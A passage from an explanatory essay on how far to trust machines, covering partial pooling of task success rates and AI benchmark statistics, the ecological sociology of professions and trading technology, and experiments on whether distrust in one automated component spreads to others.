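In a common version of the method, the statistician assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The variance of a beta distribution can be written as m(1 − m)/(s + 1), where *s* measures how tightly the rates cluster. Setting this equal to τ² and solving for *s* gives

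s = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1.

The number *s* has a convenient meaning. Knowing the machine's average is worth as much as having already watched *s* trials of the new task, with a fraction *m* of them successful. If the machine then succeeds *k* times in *n* real trials, the estimate simply combines the imagined trials with the real ones:

estimate = (s × m + k)/(s + n).

This is a weighted average. The task's own success rate, k/n, has weight n/(n + s), and the machine's average has the rest.

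A hypothetical machine averages 0.85 across its tasks in two cases, one with a small spread between tasks and the other with a large spread.

| Spread (τ) | Average counts as (s) | Record at this task | Weight of that record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11.75 trials | None | 0% | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 11.75 trials | 2 successes in 5 | 30% | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 11.75 trials | 20 successes in 50 | 81% | 0.49 |
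| 0.30 | 0.42 trials | None | 0% | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 trials | 2 successes in 5 | 92% | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 trials | 20 successes in 50 | 99% | 0.40 |

Two successes in five trials is a poor start. If the machine does nearly all tasks about equally well, bad luck explains much of this result, and the estimate falls only to 0.72. If it does some tasks far better than others, this is probably one of its bad ones, and 0.43 is a more sensible estimate. After 50 trials with the same 40% success rate, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and the estimate drops to 0.49 even if the machine's performance varies little across tasks.

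General competence should therefore count for more than the task's own record when tasks are alike and the record is short, and for less when tasks differ or the record is long. The two have equal weight when *n* equals *s*, which takes about 12 trials with the smaller spread. With the larger spread, a single trial is enough to give the task's own record more weight.

The rescue robot's success rates of 98%, 90% and 60% average 83%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives an *s* of about 2.6. After three attempts at a fourth job, the crew should therefore give those results slightly more weight than the robot's record on the other three jobs combined. Three jobs are far too few to measure a spread accurately, so 2.6 is only a rough guess.

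People who test AI systems already use such methods. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies a beta-binomial model, the kind used above, to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In one example, two AI models attempt three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Results from the smallest task are so noisy that a conventional confidence interval for the difference between the models' average scores includes zero, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the models perform equally well. Partial pooling reduces this noise. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies partial pooling to the questions within a task. The fewer observations a question has, the more its estimate moves towards the average.

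The method doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because someone has to make an assumption about τ, the spread of success rates across tasks. The benchmark paper starts with an assumption that allows a wide range of success rates, but notes that a tester could choose a stricter one, which would pull every estimate closer to the model's overall average. Believers in general competence will expect a small τ and believers in task-specific trust a large one, but they can test a machine on many tasks to see who is right.

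### What a good average can hide

A machine that always succeeds at 17 tasks and always fails at three others has an average success rate of 85%. That average may be all that matters to an engineer choosing which machine to buy, but it is badly misleading for a casualty whose rescue depends on one of the three. Critics of the general view argue that averages hide the weaknesses people most need to know about, which are rare but serious.

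One reply is that the decision to hand over a job depends on the stakes as well as the estimated chance of success. Suppose a success gains one unit and a failure loses 20. Handing the job over is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 20/21, or about 0.95. An average of 0.85 is too low, so a crew that trusts the robot on general grounds should still keep this job for itself. The worse a failure would be, the higher the estimate has to be, whether it comes from one task or from many.

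Supporters can also say that a crew should look at the spread as well as the average. For a task with no record, both machines in the table get an estimate of 0.85. Under the beta distribution, the chance that a machine's true success rate on that task is below 50% is about 0.4% when the spread is 0.10, and about 14% when it is 0.30. A crew that knows the spread can send the first machine and insist on a trial for the second. In the extreme case, the machine with 17 perfect tasks and three hopeless ones, the spread is so large that *s* is zero, and the average has no value once the crew has seen a single attempt.

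These replies answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Pooling improves estimates on the whole by moving unusual results towards the middle, but it makes an estimate worse when the unusual result is real. If the machine in the table truly succeeds at a task only 40% of the time, the estimate of 0.72 after five trials is 32 percentage points too high.

The standard teaching example shows the same effect on a strong performer. In 1975 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players to predict their batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season. The data appear in *Hierarchical Models* and in a tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project. Pooling made the predictions more accurate overall. But Roberto Clemente, who had hit .400, got a pooled estimate below .300. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the pooled estimate was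 too low and about as inaccurate as his early average.

Such errors are harmless in baseball, but in a rescue the worst of them make a machine look acceptable at the job it does worst. A crew that expects such weaknesses can guard against them by testing the machine on the dangerous jobs first, even when its average is high. This is a partial concession to the task-specific view, since the crew would be gathering task records wherever a mistake would do the most harm.

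### Whether the next task is like the others

Pooling also assumes what statisticians call exchangeability. *Hierarchical Models* defines a set of quantities as exchangeable if their joint probability distribution doesn't depend on how they are labelled. For a crew, this means having no reason, before seeing any results, to expect the robot to do better at one task than at another. The assumption fails for the rescue robot if its makers designed it for mapping and added the arm later. Its mapping results then belong in a different group from its lifting results.

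Averages for AI systems are open to the same criticism. Testers tend to choose tasks that have clear right answers and are quick to score. Users also bring tasks with vague instructions, missing information and results that nobody checks for weeks. A model's average on the first kind of task, however precisely measured, may be a poor starting point for estimating its performance on the second.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against treating repeated runs of one task as if they were additional tasks, which can make a machine's average look more precise than it is. Suppose testers run the machine with an average of 0.85 and a spread of 0.30 ten times on each of 20 tasks. If they count this as 200 independent results, the standard error of the average comes to 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 6.8, because they have sampled only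 20 tasks. Running each task 100 times lowers the mistaken figure to 0.8 points, but the correct one only to 6.7. The only way to learn much more about the machine's general competence is to try it on more tasks.

Supporters of the general view can partly meet this criticism by choosing better tasks. A firm deciding how far to trust an agent can test it on a random sample of the work that staff would hand over. Supporters can also pool results within families of similar tasks, so that a robot's record at lifting timber counts heavily towards lifting doors, while its record at mapping counts for little or nothing. This is close to D'Cruz's trust within a domain, and it means giving up a single level of trust in the machine as a whole. For a task that fits no family, the crew can assume a larger spread, so that the first few trials outweigh the average.

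Each of these repairs requires some knowledge of the tasks. Someone has to decide that doors are like timber, so choosing families raises the same reference class problem that the task-specific view faced. The general view still has an advantage when a record is short or missing, because a rough family average is better than nothing. But a sample of tasks is representative only of the work it came from. If a second firm gives the same agent the jobs its staff find hardest, the first firm's average may be wrong for the second.

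## The ecological account of actors and tasks

A success rate, for one task or many, can be measured only after someone has settled what the task is, who does it and what counts as doing it well. Sociologists who take the ecological view study how people settle these matters. They argue that a new actor changes what the work consists of, and that a change in the work affects who can do it. If they are right, competence at a fixed task can't be the whole basis of trust, because the task may change and people outside the team help decide what it is.

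The sociological idea of ecology is about groups competing for space, work and resources. It has a different origin from the psychological use of "ecological", which usually refers to James J. Gibson's theory of how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

### From neighbourhoods to professions

In the 1920s, sociologists at the University of Chicago borrowed terms from biology to explain how different groups came to live in different parts of a city. Akiyoshi's *Trust in things* (2022) gives the example of immigrants to large American cities, who settled near their work in areas they could afford, often around the central business district. Middle-class families then moved out, the mix of shops and services changed, and the changed neighbourhood affected who came next. The Chicago sociologists called these changes invasion and succession.

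Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) applied this thinking to expert work. It centers on *jurisdiction*, a profession's accepted claim to deal with a certain kind of problem. New technology or social change can weaken a profession's jurisdiction or create work that nobody controls yet. According to *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of the book, one profession may then take work from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or the two may reach an accommodation, as lawyers and accountants have. For Abbott, an occupation is a profession only if it can use abstract knowledge to claim new kinds of work.

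Librarianship is an example of a profession and its tasks changing together. Cataloguing was once a specialized skill, but after librarians wrote down its rules, it passed to clerical staff. Meanwhile, the new role of school librarian gave the profession other work. A record of how well librarians catalogued books would have been accurate but less and less useful for judging their work.

In a later article, "Linked Ecologies" (2005), Abbott treated professions, universities and politics as separate ecologies, each with its own actors and contests. He called an issue or strategy that works in two ecologies at once a "hinge". His main examples are nineteenth-century disputes over medical licensing, which belonged to both medicine and politics. Sociologists still use the framework. For example, *Ecologies of boundaries* (Blok, Lindstrøm and colleagues, 2019) applies it to emerging areas of professional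 work in Denmark.

### Machines that compete for speed

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, extended the approach to machines by studying high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities far faster than people can. *A Sociology of Algorithms* (MacKenzie, 2014) treats this trading both as an ecology in its own right and as one shaped by linked ecologies. His 2021 book on the subject draws on 337 interviews, according to a Cato Institute review.

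Some trading algorithms make standing offers to buy or sell shares, while others look for offers to accept. When the price of a related future falls, an offer to buy at the old price becomes "stale". The algorithm that made the offer races to cancel it, while others race to accept it first. MacKenzie, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Physicality of Technology* (2024), infers from a European exchange's data that the fastest systems respond in about 8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

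Success in such a race is relative. An algorithm can run as fast as it did last month and start losing because a competitor has bought a better chip or found a shorter route for its signals. People who don't trade can also affect the result. The man who led construction of the first microwave link for such trading between Chicago and New Jersey advised the owners of its towers to charge other firms that wanted space three times what he was paying.

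MacKenzie compares these conflicts to medieval disputes over milling. Feudal lords who owned watermills charged people to use them, and sometimes tried to destroy the handmills that let people avoid the fee. In Akiyoshi's retelling, an abbot in St Albans confiscated the townspeople's millstones and paved his parlour with them. About 50 years later the townspeople broke in, smashed the floor and took pieces of it home. The conflict was over who was allowed to mill and who collected the fees, so comparing how well each kind of mill ground grain would not have explained it.

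### The antenna at the New York Stock Exchange

Akiyoshi's main example, taken from MacKenzie, is the New York Stock Exchange's decision to put an antenna on the roof of its data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey. The antenna would replace 260 metres of fibre-optic cable and save half a microsecond, which threatened firms whose business depended on such small time differences. The resulting conflict involved a regulator, the local zoning board and residents, and ended with a plan to add a coil of cable to restore the delay.

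Light travels about 30 centimetres per nanosecond through air but only about 20 through glass. A signal therefore takes 1,300 nanoseconds to cover 260 metres of fibre and 867 to cover the same distance through air, a saving of 433 nanoseconds.

Official records support the outline of the story but not all its details. In April 2019 the zoning board voted 5–0 to allow two small dishes on the roof and four more on an existing pole beside the building. The board's resolution records no objections from residents. It is attached to *NYSE Mahwah Roof* (2019), a letter of complaint from the trading firm Virtu Financial to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Marketplace (2019) reported that the exchange was building the roof antennas. The exchange and its sister exchanges later told the Commission that the wireless services under review did not use the roof, and that they expected no equipment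 there.

The formal dispute was about the pole. A company in the same corporate group as the exchange had exclusive rights to it, and a rival estimated that it was 700 feet closer to the trading systems than the nearest pole open to others. By the calculation above, that saves about 0.36 microseconds. Traders could buy a connection that used the pole, for up to $45,000 a month, but competing wireless companies could not put their own equipment on it.

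The Commission approved the service in October 2020, after the exchanges agreed to remove the advantage. The rule appears in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC, NYSE American LLC* (2020) and amounts to this:

private pole's fibre ≥ public pole's fibre + (public pole's air distance − private pole's air distance).

The air distances run from each pole to the data centre at the other end of the link. If the public pole has 700 feet more fibre and is 200 feet farther from the other data centre, the exchange's affiliate must add at least 900 feet of cable. Akiyoshi describes the outcome as a return to the earlier situation, but Virtu Financial had complained that the pole already favoured the exchange's own service. The rule therefore removed an existing advantage as well as preventing a new one.

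The parties also disagreed about what an exchange does. The exchanges argued that their work was matching buyers with sellers, and that wireless links run by affiliated companies were not part of it. The Commission replied that the links were part of the marketplace, so it could regulate them. In January 2022 a federal appeals court agreed with the Commission. In the court's opinion, *Intercontinental Exchange, Inc v. SEC*, Ginsburg (2022) reasons that traders buy these expensive connections only to trade. The dispute concerned jurisdiction in both the legal sense and Abbott's, and the ruling settled which tasks belonged to the exchange.

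The case shows why a trading system's good record can be a poor guide to its future performance. How often the system won races depended on a pole and a rule about cable as well as on its own code. But the case is weaker evidence about trust, because the dispute was about fairness and nobody in it seems to have doubted that the machines worked. The same may be true of a more recent dispute in London over a radio on the roof of a stock exchange's data centre, which Bloomberg's *High Frequency Trading Triggers a Showdown Over a London Rooftop* (2025) describes.

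### Akiyoshi's argument about human–machine teams

Akiyoshi, a sociologist at Senshu University, applies the ecological view to teams of people and intelligent machines, writing "ecosystem" where Abbott writes "ecology". Akiyoshi starts with trust between people, which is usually provisional. If someone who looks like a professor walks to the front of a lecture hall, the students assume this person teaches the course and ask for proof only if something seems wrong. People trust trains and vaccines in much the same way, without knowing how the railway runs or how the immune system works.

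Trust can be narrow or broad. After one terrible appointment with a cardiologist, a patient may stop trusting that doctor, all cardiologists or the whole medical profession, depending on other circumstances.

Trust in one machine therefore does not entail trust in its category. A radiologist may rely on one program to read scans and remain suspicious of medical AI in general. The difference matters because other people often judge the category. If patients distrust medical AI, their hospital may drop the program that the radiologist has good reason to trust.

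Akiyoshi also argues that people can't separate trust in an intelligent machine from trust in the organisation behind it, because the machine carries out that organisation's goals. This is true of many decisions to adopt a machine, but not of all trust in machines. A crew can test whether a gripper holds wet concrete without knowing anything about the company that made it. The organisation matters more when the crew can't run the test and has to take the company's word.

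### Why a good record may not be enough

The main rival to this argument, as Akiyoshi presents it, is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Jongsma defended in 2021 using medical AI as their case. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Jongsma apply this idea to algorithms whose inner workings people can't follow. A doctor may be justified in trusting such an algorithm's results if there is good evidence that it is reliable.

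Durán and Jongsma accept several kinds of evidence. Developers can compare an algorithm's results with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether the results hold up when conditions change. Users can check the record of past successes and failures, and experts can contribute their knowledge of the field. None of this requires anyone to explain the algorithm's internal steps. We similarly judge other people by what they do, not by the mental processes behind it. Durán and Jongsma think that insisting on transparency would defeat the purpose of using such algorithms.

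Computational reliabilism considers robustness tests and expert knowledge as well as success rate, but its central question is still whether a system is reliable. Akiyoshi replies that reliability may be necessary for trust in medical AI but isn't sufficient, because the several groups that have to accept a system judge it by different criteria. Physicians may care most about accurate diagnosis, insurers about costs and benefits, and hospital technicians about whether the system fits their routines.

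The three could disagree while accepting the same evidence. Suppose a program finds 94% of tumours in a set of scans and radiologists working alone find 90%. The program costs £30 per scan and adds four minutes to each.

| Group | What it looks at | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Tumours detected | 94% instead of 90% |
| Insurer | Cost per extra tumour found, if 1% of patients have one | £75,000 |
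| Technicians | Extra time for 20 scans a day | 80 minutes |

The insurer's figure comes from 1,000 patients, of whom 10 have a tumour. The program finds 9.4 of these tumours on average, compared with 9.0 found without it, so £30,000 buys 0.4 extra detections. More evidence that the program finds 94% of tumours would not change the insurer's or the technicians' minds, because they already believe it.

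A defender of reliabilism can answer that the technicians trust the program's results but don't want to use it. That seems right, and it shows that the argument is ambiguous between trusting a result and accepting a system. Akiyoshi often means acceptance. Reliability isn't strictly necessary for acceptance, since people sometimes accept systems with poor records or none. It is necessary in another sense, because nobody *should* rely on a program that regularly gets diagnoses wrong, however cheap and convenient it is.

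### Where trust breaks

The argument's last step is that trust that works well inside one group can collapse when outsiders challenge it. In 2020, when the pandemic forced the United Kingdom to cancel school exams, an algorithm set pupils' grades, weighting them by each school's past results. Akiyoshi describes how this systematically lowered the grades of disadvantaged pupils. After a national controversy, grades that took account of teachers' assessments eventually replaced the algorithm's.

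The designers and the pupils could reasonably have used different standards. Grades that match a school's previous results may look plausible to someone checking the national distribution, but a strong pupil at a school with weak results cares little about the distribution and wants to know why other people's past grades affected hers. Akiyoshi borrows the sociologist Jeffrey Alexander's term "societalization" for what happens when a problem that one group had kept to itself becomes a public crisis. News coverage helps cause this, and politicians may then intervene if it suits their interests.

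#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Akiyoshi traces the software back to a decision in the 1960s to give the 737 short landing gear, which made its cargo hold easier to reach at small airports. Newer, more efficient engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them higher to keep them off the ground. This made the aircraft tend to pitch up in some conditions. Redesigning the wing would have required long and expensive certification, and Boeing chose to correct the problem with software.

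Boeing lobbied regulators to allow the changes without sharing full details with airlines or pilots. It did not tell pilots that MCAS existed until after the first crash, and neither crew had simulator training with it. When the nose dipped, the crews drew on habits from earlier 737s. In both accidents, MCAS was acting on a false reading from a single sensor. Akiyoshi leaves this out in attributing the crashes to some pilots' inability to interact correctly with the software.

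That omission matters when weighing the case. The task-specific view fits part of the disaster well, because MCAS was dangerously incompetent under one condition, a faulty sensor, and tests under that condition could have revealed it. The ecological account explains why the first crew lacked this information. They couldn't adjust their trust in MCAS because Boeing had not yet told pilots about it. In this case, relations between a manufacturer, its regulators and its customers determined what pilots knew, and so affected what happened in the cockpit from one moment to the next.

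#### ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter uses microphones, AI and human analysts to detect and locate gunfire. Prosecutors in Chicago used its evidence against Michael Williams, whom they accused of shooting a neighbour in May 2020. Williams said that someone else shot the man while Williams was giving him a lift. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. Akiyoshi treats ShotSpotter as an example of a system that has to earn the trust of people outside the group that runs it.

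The case also shows how a task can change when a machine's output passes from one group to another. Police officers who receive an alert need to know roughly where to go, and a false alarm means a wasted trip. A court deciding whether a man fired a gun needs to know exactly where the shot was fired and who fired it, and microphones can't establish the second on their own. Even an excellent record of sending officers to the right street would not have settled either question. One failed prosecution is weak evidence of how accurate ShotSpotter is overall, but it does show that an institution using evidence produced for a different purpose needs to ask what the record behind it measured.

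### The people around the software

People do some of the work that others credit to machines. Benjamin Shestakofsky studied this by observing a software firm while taking part in its work, and published the results in 2017. According to Akiyoshi's summary, workers kept the firm's algorithms useful through two kinds of labour. Teams doing "computational labour" handled repetitive information processing that the software could not yet do, while workers doing "emotional labour" dealt with clients who were reluctant to use the algorithms.

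A program's track record may therefore include work done by people. Suppose a program completes 80 of every 100 requests correctly and staff quietly repair 15 of the other 20. Customers see a 95% success rate, but that rate describes the whole service and overstates the reliability of the software alone. If the firm dismisses the staff, or sells the program to a company without such staff, the rate falls to 80% although the program hasn't changed. Shestakofsky's study covers a single firm, so it can't show how common such hidden work is, but an engineer can easily look for it by asking who handles the failures.

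Professions also change their own work in response to AI. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2023), in *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence*, studied accountants and lawyers at medium-sized English firms between 2018 and 2020, when programs were taking over some of the data review these professionals had done by hand. The researchers examined "boundary work", people's efforts to defend, move or blur the lines between their own work and other people's. A profession may compete by insisting that only its members can do a job, collaborate across the line with another group, or find that an outsider, such as a manager, has rearranged the lines.

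Faulconbridge and colleagues found that these efforts depend on one another. One change can create an opportunity for another, or need another in order to work. The professionals they studied developed new services and new collaborations with other groups, and kept much of their position. In research that the study reviews, radiologists faced a more direct challenge because AI allowed people without radiology training to do some diagnostic work. They responded partly by defining a new role for themselves.

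If an accountant who used to check every invoice now advises clients on patterns a program has found, comparing how well the two check invoices no longer settles how they should work together. The evidence is limited, though, because the fieldwork ended before ChatGPT appeared, and today's AI agents can do much more of a professional's job than those data-review tools could. The study is also about how professionals protect their interests, so it doesn't show whether they trusted the programs or relied on them well.

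### What the account offers a teammate

A firefighter at the door of a smoke-filled room needs to know how likely the robot's map is to be correct in these conditions. The insurer's opinion of the robot and the history of the fire service won't help her, while the other two views are at least meant to provide that estimate. The ecological account is better at explaining why the city bought the robot, why the firefighters' union accepted it, or why the fire service withdrew it after one well-publicised accident.

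The evidence has the same slant. Akiyoshi's paper is a review illustrated with selected cases, most of them failures whose outcomes were already known, and it contains no measurements of how people rely on machines as they work. Nearly every large failure involves several groups with different interests, so a framework about such groups will fit most failures in hindsight. A harder test would be to predict which systems will lose public trust. Abbott's theory has a similar weakness. According to *The system of professions*, it can help identify where professions will come into conflict but not who will win, because it has many variables and no formula for weighting them.

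The ecological account also doesn't establish how much trust is appropriate. Akiyoshi accepts that people can trust algorithms too much or too little, but judging this requires a measure of performance, which the account doesn't supply. The account can explain why physicians, insurers and technicians disagree about a program, but it can't determine how far a particular radiologist should trust the next result.

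Its defenders can reply that every success rate depends on a decision about what to count. Suppose a crew's log records 60 successful lifts in 100 attempts, where a lift succeeds if the robot moves the slab out of the crew's way. In 15 of those 60 lifts, the robot dropped the slab where a stretcher would have to pass, so by the paramedics' standard it succeeded 45 times. Both figures are accurate, and further trials would not show which one to use. The choice affects whether the robot looks trustworthy, and the account helps to explain who gets to make it and why a manufacturer, a commander and a paramedic might each want to.

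This is a good reply, and the planning methods of the task-specific view don't fully answer it. Interdependence and Trust Analysis, for example, includes external factors such as a rule against robots holding knives, but its users have to agree on the tasks and rules before they can fill in the table. Success rates are still necessary, though. Once the crew and the paramedics have agreed that a lift counts only if it leaves room for a stretcher, they still need to know how often the robot manages such a lift.

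A crew can apply the ecological account and still use success rates if it records, next to each rate, who defined success, who helped the machine and what rules were in force. If one of these changes, the old record becomes evidence about a related task. For example, 200 successful trials in which an engineer corrected the robot's route are only indirect evidence of how the robot will perform without the engineer. Partial pooling can still use those trials, with less weight than trials run without the engineer, and a few supervised trials without the corrections would show how much the engineer had contributed.

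## Whether trust in one function spreads to another

The task-specific view is that people should judge each of a machine's functions by its own record. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people do this. In a typical experiment, a person works with several automated aids, one of them starts to fail, and the researchers measure whether the person's trust in the others changes. People show *component-specific trust* when they judge each component by its own record and lose trust only in the one that fails. They show *system-wide trust* when they treat the components as one, so that a fault in one lowers trust in the rest.

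### The pasteurizer experiments

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated pasteurizing plant and could take manual control of it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. When one function of an automatic component worked badly, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component or in other systems. They used the automation they rated as trustworthy and monitored it less, and did the work by hand where they distrusted it.

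Distrust therefore spread within the component but not beyond it. Lee and Moray's experiments, which also used a simulated pasteurizing plant, gave a similar result. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that one of that plant's three subsystems failed occasionally while the other two worked perfectly. Trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same.

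FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Muir and Moray, from 2021, and marks it as failed. That attempt tested a different finding, about what overall trust depends on as operators gain experience. Muir and Moray expected trust to depend first on predictability (the machine behaves consistently), then on dependability (operators can count on it) and finally on faith (they believe it will cope with situations they haven't seen). *Revisiting Trust in Machines* reports that Muir and Moray's results suggested the opposite order, starting with faith.

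In the 2021 replication, undergraduates went through the same procedure, and dependability was the best predictor of their trust throughout. Unlike the original operators, they used automatic control more than manual control. The failure to replicate casts doubt on Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops, but it neither contradicts nor confirms their finding about components.

### Gauges with automated aids

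Later researchers used aviation displays, and most also found that distrust spread between components. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while tracking a moving target, a task meant to resemble flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one impression of the system's reliability instead of judging each aid separately.

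In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) describe the journal version of this experiment, in which aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. They note that the sample was small and came from one university, and that one bad aid makes up half of a two-gauge system.

Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They also dropped the tracking task and had the imperfect aid miss faults instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread without a second task, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' performance,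 but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice raised the number of gauges to eight. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never made a mistake. The unreliable aid either raised false alarms or missed faults. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark describe an experiment with the same design in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013).

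Tunstall and colleagues measured *compliance*, or acting when an aid raises an alarm, and *reliance* in the narrow sense of leaving a gauge alone while its aid is silent. False alarms and misses both changed how people treated the seven perfect aids. False alarms had a larger effect on both measures, perhaps because they are hard to overlook, whereas an operator may never notice a miss.

If people averaged the reliability of all the aids, the size of their errors would depend on the number of aids. The table shows the result when one aid is 70% reliable and the others are perfect.

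| Number of aids | Average reliability | Error for each perfect aid | Error for the faulty aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points too low | 15 points too high |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points too low | 22.5 points too high |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points too low | 26.25 points too high |

With eight aids, someone who averaged across them would trust the faulty one almost completely and the good ones only slightly too little. Researchers have mostly studied how much trust good components lose, but in a large system the bigger danger of averaging is that people will overtrust the bad one. If people average, a single fault should also reduce trust in the good aids less as their number grows. If trust in the good aids falls by much more than four points out of 100 in an eight-gauge system, people must be giving the failures more weight than a simple average would.

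### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Rice and colleagues tested whether the effect appears when people only imagine a failure. In their first study, 94 Americans read about a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and that the pilot blamed the automation, while others read about the same flight without the failure. Everyone rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitor. In the second study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car. For some of them, the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. All 120 rated their trust in the fuel light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

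Both failures lowered trust across the five devices. Rice and colleagues measured the effect by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after removing the variation due to other factors. It was 0.37 for the masks and 0.33 for the fuel light, which psychologists would usually call large. These figures probably overstate the spread, because they include the failed device, which lost more trust than the others. The drop in trust also differed considerably between devices, with a partial eta squared of 0.29 in the first study and 0.30 in the second, so people evidently distinguished between the devices even though a failure in one affected how they rated the rest.

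Rice and colleagues also found that people who reported stronger negative feelings when automation fails lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. These feelings explained 21% of the variation in lost trust in the first study and 18% in the second. Age, gender, income and education did not predict the loss, but this is weak evidence that they don't matter, because in the first analysis the researchers selected from 12 possible predictors using data from only 49 people.

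Ratings of an imagined flight are weaker evidence than behaviour. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that people may act differently from how they say they would, and that trained pilots might respond differently from the public. The gauge experiments are more convincing on this point because they recorded whether participants followed the aids.

### Drones that look different

Drones are closer to teammates than gauges are. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four simulated drones that identified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received feedback about performance, they checked the drones' identifications more often and for longer, and made more mistakes themselves. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although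 those three were always right. Lopez and colleagues note that the feedback stopped participants from trusting all four drones equally, but didn't stop the inaccurate drone from lowering trust in the others.

Walliser and colleagues recommend carefully designed cues and training to reduce the effect. Changing the drones' appearance doesn't seem to be enough. In an experiment that Lopez and colleagues review, Kluck and colleagues compared four similar-looking drones with four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Distrust spread in both groups. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still saw each machine as just another drone.

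### When distrust stays put

Differences in function may matter more than differences in appearance. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, participants supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. The automation for one task, which involved animals, became less reliable in the second of three blocks. Trust fell for that task only, and attempts to repair it before the third block did not work. Coding problems in another task, which involved dials, compromised the findings, so they only tentatively support the idea that distrust stays within similar functions.

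Dissimilar functions can't be the whole explanation, because distrust spread between oxygen masks and landing gear, which have little in common. One difference is that Rice and colleagues' participants never saw the other devices work, so the failure was their only evidence. Atchley's participants, like Muir and Moray's operators, could watch the other automation.

Experience and time pressure may also explain why the results differ. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three experiments in this field ran over several days (two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan), and that these are among the few that found component-specific trust. Most others gave novices about an hour with the system. Many also kept participants busy with a second task or a deadline, which can make using the automation fully seem like the only way to keep up. Operators with more time to learn and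 more freedom to choose may find it easier to judge each component separately, but Lopez and colleagues say nobody has yet tested the effect of experience directly.

In their own experiment, 82 students chose whether to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, one per room, each with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. During the next 48, it was 60% reliable in the living room and still perfect in the other rooms. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

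| Assistants | Room | Mean trust before the fault | Mean trust after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice | Other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | Living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices | Other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, which is the component-specific pattern. With one voice, trust also changed in the other rooms, where it rose. Lopez and colleagues treat this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room coincided with a change in trust in the rest. With the gauges, by contrast, a bad aid lowered trust in good ones. Perhaps the reliable rooms seemed better by comparison with the unreliable one.

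Lopez and colleagues also consider whether the one-voice students were correcting their trust, which had started far too low for automation that never failed. If so, a single voice led to better calibration, because those students ended up trusting the perfect rooms at 65, compared with 42 for the four-voice students. Component-specific trust is therefore not necessarily accurate. The number of voices made no significant difference to how often students used the automation.

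People may also differ in how they respond. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes an exploratory study in which Chung and Yang asked people to evaluate one agent in the presence of another. They found the three patterns they were looking for. Some people showed *assimilation*, in which trust in one agent moves towards trust in the other, so a bad partner lowers trust in a good agent. Fewer showed *contrast*, in which a bad partner makes a good agent look better. Others showed no bias and judged the agent as they would have if it were alone.

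Such variation makes group averages hard to interpret. Suppose half the people in a group lower their trust in a good agent by 20 points because its partner failed, 30% don't change theirs, and 20% raise theirs by 10. The average drop is 8 points, although nobody's trust fell by 8. Someone who relied on the average would conclude that the failure slightly lowered everyone's trust in the good agent, when it lowered trust substantially in half the group and not at all in the rest.

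### From one AI system to another

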